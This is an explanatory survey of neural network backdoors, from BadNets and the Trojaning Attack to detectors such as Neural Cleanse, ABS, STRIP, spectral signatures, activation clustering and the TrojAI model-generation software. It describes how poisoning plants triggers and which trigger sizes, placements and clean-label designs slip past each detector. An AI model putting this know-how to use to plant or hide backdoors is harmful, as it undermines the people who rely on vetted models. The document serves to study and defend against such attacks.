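# Detecting and removing neural network backdoors as new attacks appear

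## What a backdoor is and how detectors are scored

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a behaviour that someone deliberately hides in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. On all other inputs the network works normally. Research on backdoors began to grow quickly in 2017 with image classifiers. By 2020, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) listed attacks on models for text, audio, code completion and game playing. Defenders have mostly designed detectors for the triggers known at the time, and attackers have then switched to other kinds.

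In *BadNets*, one of the works that started the field, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a network that sorts US road signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The backdoor was meant to make the network read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever the sign bore a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target, the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. They planted the backdoor by poisoning, which means altering part of the training data. Some training images showed stop signs with the square added and the label changed to "speed limit".

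Two numbers describe the result. Here f is the classifier, x is a photograph with true label y, T(x) is the same photograph with the sticker added, and t is the target.

- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test photographs for which f(x) = y.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of stickered photographs for which f(T(x)) = t.

Clean accuracy was 90.0% for an honestly trained network and 89.3% for the backdoored one, which had an ASR of 90.3% on stop signs. Gu and his co-authors also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real note stuck on it, and the backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

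Putting the yellow square on the signs also lowered the honest network's accuracy, from 90.0% to 82.0%. So a few extra errors when an odd object is present don't prove tampering. The evidence of tampering in this example is that the errors land on one chosen label nine times out of ten.

Backdoors differ in ways that affect detection. A source-specific backdoor has a trigger that works only on inputs of certain classes, such as stop signs. An input-dependent trigger changes form from one input to the next. Gao and colleagues observed in 2020 that most attacks and defences still dealt with triggers that work on every class, and that most defences assumed the trigger was a fixed pattern.

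### Why ordinary testing misses it

Suppose a company sends its training photographs and a network design to a contractor and gets a trained network back. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, the company keeps some photographs to itself and accepts the network if its accuracy on them reaches an agreed figure. The attacker never sees those photographs but doesn't need to, because none of them shows the yellow square that triggers the backdoor. The loss of 0.7 points in accuracy would not raise suspicion. A version of the attack that used a flower as the trigger scored 90.2%, slightly higher than the network without a backdoor.

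The yellow-square backdoor lowered accuracy on speed-limit signs from 88.3% in the clean network to 82.9%, but a gain on warning signs kept the average up. A buyer would need a clean version of the same network to notice the drop, and wouldn't need the contractor if they already had one.

Testing a model with triggers fails because the defender does not know which triggers to test. The attacker can pick any patch or object, and has reason to pick an uncommon one. According to IARPA's *TrojAI*, the public description of a detection programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, a trigger that appeared often in normal use would disrupt the model's ordinary work and make its users suspicious. Its example is a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian.

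### Two things that resemble a backdoor

An adversarial example is an input altered so that an untampered model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies this as evasion and gives the example of black and white stickers that made a road-sign classifier fail. In evasion, the attacker has to compute a pattern that exploits weaknesses the model already has. A backdoor attack can also use a sticker to make a car misread a sign, but the attacker chooses the pattern first and trains the model to respond to it, so the sticker can be as plain as a yellow square.

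A backdoor trigger can be hard to distinguish from a universal adversarial patch, a single computed pattern that fools a clean model on many or all inputs. Gao and colleagues call such a patch a "ghost" backdoor. They add that a planted trigger usually succeeds much more often, so a detector can use the success rate as evidence, though the difference is only one of degree. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes how the test team tried to make its models both accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that a strong response to a patch would more likely indicate a backdoor.

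Poisoning that corrupts the training data only to make the model less accurate in general is easier to distinguish from a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues class it as an attack on availability, and backdoor poisoning as an attack on integrity. The practical difference is that the owner of a generally bad model finds out. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on jointly trained models, in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. Anyone who tested the model on a validation set would have seen this. A backdoor has to survive that check, so Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, count unchanged performance on clean inputs among its distinguishing features.

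### Three ways in

Attackers most often plant a backdoor through the training data. They can do this without access to the model, for example by contributing to a public collection of images. The share of poisoned data can be very small. Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks that poisoned 1% of the data in one setting and 0.005% in another. In "clean-label" poisoning, each altered image keeps its correct label, so a person who looks through the set sees nothing wrong.

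An attacker who has the model can change its weights, the numbers learned in training, without altering the training data. The attacker is likely someone who downloads a popular model, tampers with it and uploads it again under a similar name. Editing the weights directly takes far fewer examples than retraining.

The third route is the architecture, the plan of layers and operations that the weights fit into. An attacker can hide the behaviour in, for instance, an altered activation function or pooling layer. Reese and colleagues left this route out of the TrojAI tests, reasoning that a buyer can compare the delivered design with the published one and ask about any differences. That seems fair for standard designs, but less so when the supplier uses its own.

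Jin and colleagues add software libraries and hardware to this list, and Gao and colleagues describe attacks that flip bits of a model's weights in the memory of a running server. No inspection before deployment can catch these bit-flip attacks, because the model is still clean then.

### Four points of defence

A defender's options depend on what the defender has access to. A defender who has the training data can, at least in principle, find the mislabelled stop signs in it. Often nobody downstream has that data. Where they do, it may be too large to vet, and IARPA describes the vast public data sets behind current models as impractical to secure or monitor.

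A buyer of a finished model holds its weights and can run it, perhaps with a few clean photographs, but has no example of the trigger and does not know whether there is one. TrojAI concentrated on this situation because so many organisations buy or download their models. To check for a trigger, the buyer can use trigger inversion, which searches by optimisation for an input change that forces the model to one output. The search can run over pixels or words, or in feature space, meaning the model's internal activations. Weight analysis looks for signs of a backdoor in statistics of the model's parameters, without using any inputs. A defender with many sample models can also train a learned detector, a classifier that tells clean models from backdoored ones. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) states that inspecting a model takes expertise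 or heavy computing but happens only once, whereas inputs must be checked for as long as they arrive.

A filter does that continuing check at run time. Its operator has a working model and a stream of inputs. Unlike the buyer, the operator can examine the real trigger, because it is in the picture when an attack comes. But the filter has limited time, and one in a car has to recognise the yellow square before the car reaches the junction.

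The last option is to repair the model, which is called removal or mitigation (terms that sometimes also cover run-time filtering). The defender holds the weights, usually with some clean data, and changes the model so that the trigger no longer works. Gao and colleagues distinguish blind removal, which a defender applies without first checking whether the model has a backdoor, from removal after a detector has flagged the model, which is usually more efficient. Repair tends to reduce clean accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model was clean all along. If the model was backdoored, part of the behaviour may remain. The TrojAI score for repairs accounts for both risks by multiplying the fraction of the ASR that the repair eliminated by the fraction of clean accuracy that it kept.

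### Scoring a detector

A detector of backdoored models typically gives each model an estimated probability of having a backdoor. The user sets a threshold and flags every model above it. A clean model above the threshold is a false positive, and a backdoored model below it is a false negative. Lowering the threshold tends to reduce false negatives but increase false positives.

False positives were a problem throughout TrojAI. Reese and colleagues report that detectors often flagged plain misclassification, because a badly trained network that keeps confusing two kinds of sign looks much like one that was attacked. A model can also acquire trigger-like weaknesses, called natural trojans, through ordinary training with no attacker. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass can come to rely on the grass to recognize them.

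The usual summary of a detector's performance is ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of backdoored models caught against the share of clean models wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean one, with ties counting half. For example, if three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the backdoored model has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

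Cross-entropy scores the probabilities themselves. If the detector gives a model probability p of being backdoored, the penalty is −ln p when the model is backdoored and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A detector that always outputs 0.5 scores ln 2, about 0.69. Confident errors raise the score sharply. A detector that always outputs 0.99 or 0.01 and is right on eight models out of ten scores about 0.93, which is worse than always outputting 0.5. Changing its outputs to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the score to 0.50, although the detector is no better at telling backdoored models from clean ones.

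Teams in TrojAI soon learned this and started clipping their probabilities. The programme first used cross-entropy as its main measure, then switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, so such adjustments don't affect it. The switch made sense for comparing methods, but it left users to choose a threshold, and a high ROC-AUC does not guarantee that any threshold is good enough for a particular job.

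How accurate a scanner needs to be depends on how rare backdoors are. For example, say a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If it checks a repository of 100,000 models in which 1 in 1,000 is backdoored, it will flag 90 of the 100 backdoored models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. About 1.8% of the 5,085 flagged models will have a backdoor.

On a test set in which half the models are backdoored, about 95% of the same scanner's flags would be correct. TrojAI's test team produced 19,264 models for such sets, roughly half of them with backdoors. Nobody knows the rate outside test sets. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers had not yet turned up in the wild, and that running TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories had revealed no coordinated attack. The 1 in 1,000 rate is therefore only an illustration,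 and the true rate may be much lower.

The scanner in the example is still useful for clearing models, since only about 1 in 9,500 of those it passes is backdoored, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the scan. Its flags are harder to act on, because the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for even half of them to be correct. If a second scanner of the same quality were run on the flagged models, about 24% of those it also flagged would be backdoored, assuming the two scanners make mistakes independently. That assumption is doubtful because a clean model with a trigger-like weakness, called a natural trojan, may well set off both.

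## The first attacks and the detectors built for them, 2017 to 2019

Researchers designed most of the detectors of 2018 and 2019 with two attacks in mind, BadNets and the Trojaning Attack. In both, the trigger is small and looks the same on every input. Each detector relies on some property of such triggers, such as covering few pixels or exciting a few neurons very strongly.

### Small, fixed triggers

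Besides the stop-sign backdoor, Gu and colleagues also backdoored a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in ordinary MNIST images. They tried all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. The ASR was at least 99.91% each time, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In another version, the trigger made the network read each digit as the next one up, which worked on 99.4% of images. That network's error on clean digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor.

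Neither version sends every input to one label, because each of the 90 single-digit attacks affects only one digit and the next-digit attack has ten targets. Wang, Yao and colleagues simplified this in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). When they reproduced BadNets to test their detector, they gave all the poisoned images the same target label, and they defined a backdoor as something that sends arbitrary inputs to one label.

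Gu and his co-authors also looked for the backdoor inside their networks. In the last layer that extracts visual features in an American road-sign network, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. These neurons survived retraining. After the researchers retrained the network's final layers on Swedish road signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. An American network without a backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

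The BadNets attacker controls the training. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attacker can also backdoor a finished network they have downloaded, without its training data. The attacker chooses the trigger's shape, then uses the network to compute colours that make the trigger strongly activate a few internal neurons. The attacker then retrains the network to link those neurons to the target output.

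They attacked five networks. In a face recogniser, a logo covering 7% of the photograph made the network identify 95.5% of the faces in the original data, and 100% of those in an outside collection, as one chosen person. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by 2.6 points. The attack success rate was 100% for networks that process speech and estimate age, whose clean accuracy fell by 3 and 0.2 points respectively. For a network that judges whether a sentence is positive, a five-word trigger in a 64-word text had a success rate of 90.8%. In a driving simulator, a roadside billboard made the car veer right off the road.

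A bigger trigger raised the ASR and did less harm to clean accuracy. In one series of tests on the face recogniser, a trigger covering 4% of the image had an ASR of 71.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 22.8 points. At 10% of the image, the ASR was 100% and clean accuracy did not fall at all. People could see a bigger trigger more easily, but an attacker who doesn't expect anyone to be looking has little reason to keep it small.

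Liu and colleagues suggested a simple test for backdoors, which checks whether a network's wrong predictions are concentrated on one label. The mistakes of their backdoored face recogniser were, while those of the original network were spread almost evenly across labels. But when Wang and colleagues tried the test on their own backdoored networks, it consistently missed the one trained on German traffic signs.

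### Searching for a small trigger

Earlier defences such as fine-pruning, which removes neurons that do little on clean inputs, started from a model already known to have a backdoor. Wang and his co-authors designed Neural Cleanse to detect whether a model has a backdoor and identify its target label. The method is for someone who has bought a finished model, and it requires some correctly labelled clean images.

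The idea is that a trigger works as a shortcut. Making an honest network read every digit as a 7 takes a large change to the images. If the network has a backdoor with target 7, adding the trigger is enough. Let δ(i) be the smallest change that sends images of all other classes to label i, let t be the target, and let |T| be the size of the trigger. Then

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other label i.

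The left-hand inequality follows from the definition of a backdoor, provided the trigger works on every class. The right-hand one assumes that attackers keep triggers much smaller than the changes that would be needed with a clean network.

The detector estimates δ for one label at a time, by trigger inversion. It searches for a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern p, which holds a colour for each pixel. Applied to a clean image x, they give the altered image

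x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p.

Where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was, where m is 1 the pattern replaces it, and in between the two blend. Real patches are all or nothing, but allowing fractions lets the search proceed by small steps, as in ordinary training. For a candidate label i, it looks for the m and p that minimise

ℓ(i, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over the clean images. The first term is the classification loss, which is low when the network labels the altered images i. The second is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values, so a solid patch of 4 × 4 pixels has a norm of 16. The weight λ sets how much a large mask costs. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the result still sent more than 99% of the clean images to label i.

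After repeating the search for every label, the defender has one mask per label and looks for a norm that is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues used the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. The defender takes the median of the norms, works out how far each norm lies from it, and takes the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a label is then

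|norm − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. A label is suspect if its index exceeds 2 and its norm is below the median.

For example, suppose a network with ten labels yields mask norms of 62, 64, 66, 68, 69, 70, 71, 72, 75 and 15. The median is 68.5, and the median distance from it is 3.0. The last label is 53.5 from the median, so it scores 53.5/(1.4826 × 3.0), or about 12, and the detector flags it.

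If the attacker had used a trigger that needs a larger mask, the last norm might have been 63 instead of 15. The median and the MAD would stay the same, but the index would drop to 5.5/4.45, or about 1.2, and the detector would miss the backdoor. The clean label with a norm of 62 would look slightly more suspicious than the backdoored one. The cut-off is a norm of about 59.6, so a clean label with a norm of 59 would raise a false alarm.

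The index also depends on most labels being clean. If five of the ten labels had backdoors with mask norms of 15 and the other five had norms from 68 to 72, the median would be 41.5, and each backdoored label would score about 0.7.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They planted four of the backdoors themselves, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image, and took the other two networks from the Trojaning Attack. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean networks were all below 2.

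| Network | Labels | Original trigger | Recovered mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojaning Attack, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojaning Attack, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the search recovered a pattern close to the white square, in the right place. In the last two, it found a much smaller pattern elsewhere in the image that had the same effect. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the Trojaning Attack's design, which ties the target to neurons that many different patterns can excite. The original square covered 7% of the photograph, which might have been large enough to make detection difficult, but the detector only had to find the smallest pattern with the same effect, which covered 0.6%.

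In the backdoored YouTube Face network, the method also flagged 23 clean labels. Wang and colleagues argue that these labels are easier to attack than the rest, so the warning is still useful. But an index of 2 is a loose cut-off for a network with so many labels. If the norms followed a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 clean labels would be flagged by chance. None were flagged in the clean YouTube Face network, so the norms evidently don't follow that distribution closely, and the 95% confidence attached to an index of 2 is only a rough guide.

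The search's running time grows with the number of labels. On YouTube Face, it took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in all. Stopping the search early for all but the likely target labels cut this to 1.3 hours.

The same paper reports where the method fails. On the traffic-sign network, a white square larger than 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, needed a mask as large as those of clean labels, and the index fell below 2. The limit was 18% of the image for MNIST and 39% for YouTube Face. More labels generally help here, because a clean network that tells many classes apart needs larger changes before it confuses them all. The method also missed backdoors with many targets. The index became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs had their own backdoor, and for MNIST the limit was 3 of the 10 digits. In these cases the search still recovered the triggers and only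 the comparison between labels failed, so a person inspecting the recovered patterns might have noticed them.

When nine triggers led to one target, a single run found only one, so Wang and colleagues used each recovered trigger to retrain the network and then searched again. Three rounds brought the attack success rate of all nine below 5%.

A source-specific backdoor violates the left-hand inequality above because its trigger has no effect on images outside the source class. Wang and colleagues changed the search to try every pair of source and target labels, and it found the one MNIST backdoor they tested. But this multiplies the running time by the number of labels. A single pass on YouTube Face takes 5.2 hours, so searching every pair would take about 278 days on the same machine. They proposed a faster way of dividing up the pairs but did not evaluate it.

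Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and fixed, that it works on inputs from every class, and that few classes are targets. Its success on six networks is weak evidence of how often those conditions hold. In 2020 Karra and colleagues ran it on 2,160 backdoored models.

### Stimulating single neurons

Yingqi Liu, first author of the Trojaning Attack, also led the team behind *ABS*, short for artificial brain stimulation (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019). *ABS* reports weaknesses of Neural Cleanse that Neural Cleanse's own tests had not revealed. The team planted a backdoor in a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a yellow rectangle as the trigger and "airplane" as the target. For the airplane label, Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle 60% of the time and produced a pattern that looked like a wing the other 40%. A wing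 also makes the network answer "airplane", and the search cannot distinguish it from a planted trigger.

Trigger size was a tighter limit than before. On a CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse caught every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those at 6%, and none above that. It also caught fewer backdoors when it had fewer clean images. In another comparison at 6%, it detected about 67% with all 50,000 training images and 20% with one image per class. Liu and colleagues had a rival method to promote and used different networks from Wang and colleagues, so these figures don't contradict the earlier limits of 18% and 39%, but they suggest that those limits don't carry over from one network to another.

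ABS starts from neurons instead of pixels. It runs the network on a clean image and records every neuron's activation. It then varies one neuron's activation while holding the others in the same layer fixed, and records how each label's score changes. In an example from the paper, a neuron has an activation of 20 on an ordinary picture of an airplane. Raising it to 70 increases the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2 and changes the network's prediction.

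In the networks Liu and colleagues studied, each score plotted against the neuron's activation is a chain of straight-line segments. Computing the chain exactly can take on the order of Nᵏ steps for k layers of N neurons, and it took hours on a large network. They therefore sampled activation values, and took extra samples wherever three neighbouring points did not lie on a line, to avoid missing a narrow peak.

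Many ordinary neurons also raise some label's score. To pick out the suspicious ones, let Z(y, v, x) be the score of label y on clean image x when the neuron's activation is v, and let Z₀(y, x) be the score before any stimulation. The lift that the neuron gives to label y is

lift(y) = min over x of [max over v of Z(y, v, x) − Z₀(y, x)],

where x ranges over the clean images of other classes. Taking the minimum removes neurons that matter only for some pictures, since a trigger ought to work on all of them. The scanner ranks neurons by the gap between their largest lift and their second largest. A neuron that stands for a feature shared by two classes lifts both, so its gap is small, whereas a neuron tied to a backdoor lifts the target alone.

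For each of the ten highest-ranked neurons, the scanner tries to construct a trigger that raises the neuron's activation while leaving the rest of its layer nearly unchanged. It then applies the trigger to clean images not used in the search. The model's score is the share of these images that it classifies as the target class. If a neuron's activation cannot rise without changing others in its layer, the resulting trigger is usually weak, so this step eliminates many false candidates.

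Liu and colleagues ran ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, far more than earlier work had used. Some of the backdoored models came from the BadNets and Trojaning Attack papers. Others had triggers that were patches, faint patterns spread over the image, or one of two Instagram colour filters, which alter each photograph's pixels differently. ABS needed only one clean image per label. The triggers it recovered worked on 77% to 100% of images in the backdoored models, and on 100% for most groups of models.

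Most clean models had low scores, but for two CIFAR-10 network designs the highest score was 80%. Some of the "triggers" that ABS recovered from these models were natural trojans that resembled antlers. They made the models classify other pictures as deer, because most deer in CIFAR-10 have antlers. The lowest-scoring backdoored model, a road-sign detector, scored 77%, so no single cut-off separates all the backdoored models from all the clean ones. Within each data set the two groups did not overlap, though the gap was sometimes only 10 points. Liu and colleagues proposed comparing a suspect neuron with 100 random neurons from the same model, but they published the raw scores instead of the resulting verdicts.

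ABS mainly assumes that one compromised neuron is enough to raise the target's score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attack could spread the effect over several neurons that matter only in combination. Stimulating groups of neurons would need little new code, but the number of groups to try would be enormous. Like Neural Cleanse, ABS assumes a trigger that works on inputs of every class, and it allows for only one trigger per target.

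### Checking inputs as they arrive

Neural Cleanse and ABS both inspect a trained model, whereas *STRIP* (2019) filters inputs at run time. It blends many copies of each incoming picture with different clean images chosen at random, then runs the network on all of the blends. Blending usually disturbs the features that the network relies on, so an ordinary picture gets a variety of labels, but a picture with a strong trigger tends to get the target label every time.

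Shannon entropy measures the variety. If qᵢ is the share of blended copies that the network gives label i, then

H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

With three labels and 100 blended copies of an ordinary stop sign, the road-sign network might label 40 copies "stop", 35 "speed limit" and 25 "warning", which gives an entropy of about 1.56 bits. For a stop sign with the yellow square, it might label 98 copies "speed limit" and 2 "warning", which gives about 0.14 bits. The operator measures the entropy of clean inputs beforehand, sets a threshold and rejects any input whose entropy is below it.

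The operator needs only the network's outputs and some clean images. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019), which extends the method beyond images, counts this as an advantage over scanners that examine a model's parameters or run a computationally heavy search for the trigger. Because the filter works on outputs, it does not depend on the network's design. The number of targets the attacker chose also doesn't matter, since the filter tests each input separately.

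The same paper states that the filter relies on the trigger being "input-agnostic", meaning that it works on any input. If the backdoor is source-specific, blending may hide the stop sign that the trigger needs, and the labels then vary as they would for a clean picture. A trigger computed for one photograph may also stop working once another image is blended over that photograph. Conversely, a clean picture with one dominant feature can keep its label through the blends and cause a false alarm.

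An operator can run STRIP on any model, although Liu and colleagues objected in the ABS paper that it presupposes a model already known to have a backdoor. The objection is partly fair because the filter cannot reveal a backdoor until someone uses the trigger, which is too late for a buyer deciding whether to accept the model.

### Finding the poisoned training data

Two methods from 2018 use a network's activations to find poisoned training examples, which the defender deletes before training the final model. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data, then compares the activations of all examples that share a label. In the road-sign example, the "speed limit" class would contain both real speed-limit signs and stop signs with a yellow square. The network gives both the same label for different reasons, so their activations may differ.

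The method of Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looks for a direction in feature space in which a few examples stick out. Let R(x) be the activations for example x, and R̄ their average over the class. The defender subtracts R̄ from every R(x), stacks the results in a matrix, and uses singular value decomposition to find the direction v along which the activations vary most. Each example gets the score

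((R(x) − R̄)·v)².

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again.

This works when the gap between the poisoned and clean examples adds enough variance to determine the direction of v. If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned, and the poisoned examples lie on average a distance d from the clean ones, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in its direction. Suppose the variance is otherwise 1 in every direction. With 5% poisoned and d = 10, the gap adds 4.75, so v points from the clean examples towards the poisoned ones. A typical poisoned example then scores about 91 and a clean one about 1.3. With d = 1, the gap adds less than 0.05, and v is likely to follow some harmless difference such as lighting.

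Tran and his co-authors tested the method on BadNets-style backdoors, which use a visible trigger and a false label. They reported that it often removed all the poisoned examples, and that after retraining, the error on triggered inputs was within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data. They also suggested that attackers would have to prevent the signature from forming to avoid detection.

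*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) described an attack that got past that barrier. Its poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class and show no trigger. The test favoured the defence, which was given the class that contained the poison and allowed to flag 135 images when only 100 were poisoned. It still found none of the poisoned images for most of the class pairs tested, and almost half in the best case. The activations of poisoned and clean images lay too close together for the defence to separate them, as in the example with d = 1.

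The method was still in use in 2025, when *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* applied it to models that process program code. Attacks on such models have reached an ASR of 100% with 1% of the data poisoned. By the formula above, poisoned examples at that rate must be about ten times the ordinary spread away from the clean ones for the gap to add as much variance as the class already has.

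*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen et al., 2018) uses the same data differently. For each label, the defender takes the activations of the last hidden layer, reduces them to fewer dimensions, and splits the examples into two groups with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until they settle. Chen and colleagues tried several other clustering algorithms and found k-means the best for speed and accuracy. They applied the method to images and text, including film reviews with a poisoned "negative" class.

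*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means returns two groups whether or not anyone has poisoned the data. The defender therefore needs a further test, such as the silhouette score. For each example, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to those in the other group. The score is (b − a)/max(a, b), averaged over all examples. With a = 2 and b = 8 it is 0.75, which suggests two distinct kinds of example. With a = 4 and b = 5 it is 0.2, which suggests that k-means has split a single group in two.

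The 2021 overview reports that subtle triggers, such as a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, make the separation that such methods depend on less clear. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a harder test, using natural trojans found in clean networks. The silhouette scores of image sets with and without triggered examples overlapped, and many of the highest scores belonged to sets without any. Chen and colleagues had not designed the method for this case, in which the training data was not poisoned. The result still shows that two well-separated groups are weak evidence of an attack, because an ordinary class can divide just as clearly.

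The table sets out what each detector requires and which attacks its designers tried it on.

| Detector | Access needed | Assumption | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Model weights and clean images | Small, fixed trigger that works on all classes; few targets | White squares of the BadNets kind, with variants in size and number; Trojaning Attack |
| ABS | Model weights and one clean image per label | One compromised neuron is enough; one trigger per target, effective on all classes | Patches, faint patterns, Trojaning Attack, two colour filters |
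| STRIP | Model outputs, clean images and incoming inputs | Fixed trigger that works on any input and survives blending | Fixed triggers on images, with a later extension to other kinds of input |
| Spectral signatures | Training data and a model trained on it | Poisoned examples stand apart along one direction | Mislabelled images with a visible trigger |
| Activation clustering | Training data and a model trained on it | Poisoned and clean examples form two separate groups | Mislabelled images and film reviews |

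## Karra and colleagues test a detector on 2,160 backdoored models, 2020

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored networks, and Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177. Both teams chose the backdoored models for testing their own detectors. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) asked whether a detector that finds one trigger, planted in one way, also finds a different trigger or one planted differently. They also complained that published results were hard to reproduce because every team had its own way of poisoning data and training models.

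Karra and colleagues wrote a program that generates backdoored models in bulk, so that anyone could test an existing detector on far more kinds of backdoor than its designers had tried. All three researchers worked at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and IARPA funded the work. The software package, trojai, shares its name with the agency's detection programme.

### How the software makes models

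The package has two modules. The first, datagen, builds the poisoned data, and the second, modelgen, trains networks on it.

The data module has four kinds of building block. An Entity is a sample or a piece of one, such as a photograph of a road sign, a Post-it note or a sentence. A Transform changes an entity, for example by rotating it, resizing it or applying an Instagram filter. A Merge combines two entities, either at a fixed position or at a random one. A Pipeline sets the order of the transforms and merges. To put a small mark on a handwritten digit, the pipeline takes the digit and the mark as entities, optionally rotates the mark, and merges the two.

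A researcher can swap a single block to compare two triggers that differ only in shape or only in position. The blocks also support triggers other than patches. One example script applies a colour filter to CIFAR-10 photographs, and another inserts a sentence into positive film reviews and flips their labels.

Making the images does not yet decide which of them a network will learn from, or with what labels. An experiment file records that. Each line names an image or text and gives its true label, the label used in training, and whether the trigger is present. For a backdoor that turns a 4 into a 5, the training file would contain lines like these:

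| File | True label | Training label | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
| 4 with the mark | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Plain 7 | 7 | 7 | No |

Every experiment has three such files, one each for the training data, the test data without the trigger and the test data with it. According to *Getting Started*, TrojAI's documentation, the clean and altered copies of an image have the same file name in different folders. A researcher can therefore generate the images once and use them in several experiments, say with 5% and with 50% of the examples poisoned. The files also let another team check exactly what a network was trained on, which addresses the complaint about reproducibility.

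The training module reads the files and trains a new network of the chosen design. It repeats this as many times as the user asks, on one computer or across a cluster. It then measures accuracy on clean test data, on test data containing the trigger, and on the clean examples of the classes that the attacker poisoned.

The last measurement shows a fault that overall accuracy can hide. About a tenth of MNIST images are 4s, so a network that misread half of the clean 4s as 5s would lose only about 5 points of overall accuracy, but its accuracy on clean 4s would be about 50%.

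### The 144 configurations

Karra and colleagues used MNIST for their main experiment. They planted the same backdoor every time, intended to make the model classify a 4 with the trigger as a 5, and varied five other factors.

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50% |
| Trigger pattern | Reverse lambda or random rectangle |
| Placement | Fixed or moving from image to image |
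| Rotation of the trigger | None or rotated |
| Batch size in training | 16, 32 or 64 images |

The reverse lambda is a small mark shaped like a mirrored Greek letter. The random rectangle has pixels switched on or off at random and looks like a QR code. The poisoning rates are presumably percentages of the 4s, since there aren't enough 4s to make up half of the data set. If so, a rate of 5% means altering about 0.5% of all training images.

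The number of combinations is 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 144. Karra and his co-authors trained 15 networks for each combination, 2,160 in total, all with the same small convolutional design. They then ran Neural Cleanse on every network.

Some of these networks had backdoors that did not work, and it would be unfair to count a missed one against a detector. The results therefore include only networks that reached at least 95% on both clean and triggered data. On triggered data, this is an ASR of at least 95%, the share of marked 4s that the network labelled as 5s.

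Of the 540 networks with a reverse lambda in a fixed position, 523 passed. When the mark moved but did not rotate, only 134 of 270 did. With the moving mark, far fewer networks passed at the higher poisoning rate, 6 of 45 at 50% compared with 41 of 45 at 5%. One likely reason is that at 50% the training data contains as many 4s labelled "5" as 4s labelled "4", and a network that can't reliably detect a moving mark can't determine which label applies. The random rectangle was easier to learn, and 29 of 45 networks passed with the same settings and a rate of 50%.

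Networks trained on batches of 16 took an average of 14.1 passes through the data, against 17.9 for batches of 64, with similar success on triggered images. Karra and colleagues suggest that a larger share of a small batch is triggered, which helps the network learn both tasks at once. But the average share is the same at any batch size. A simpler explanation is that a network adjusts its weights after every batch, so it makes four times as many adjustments per pass with batches of 16 as with batches of 64.

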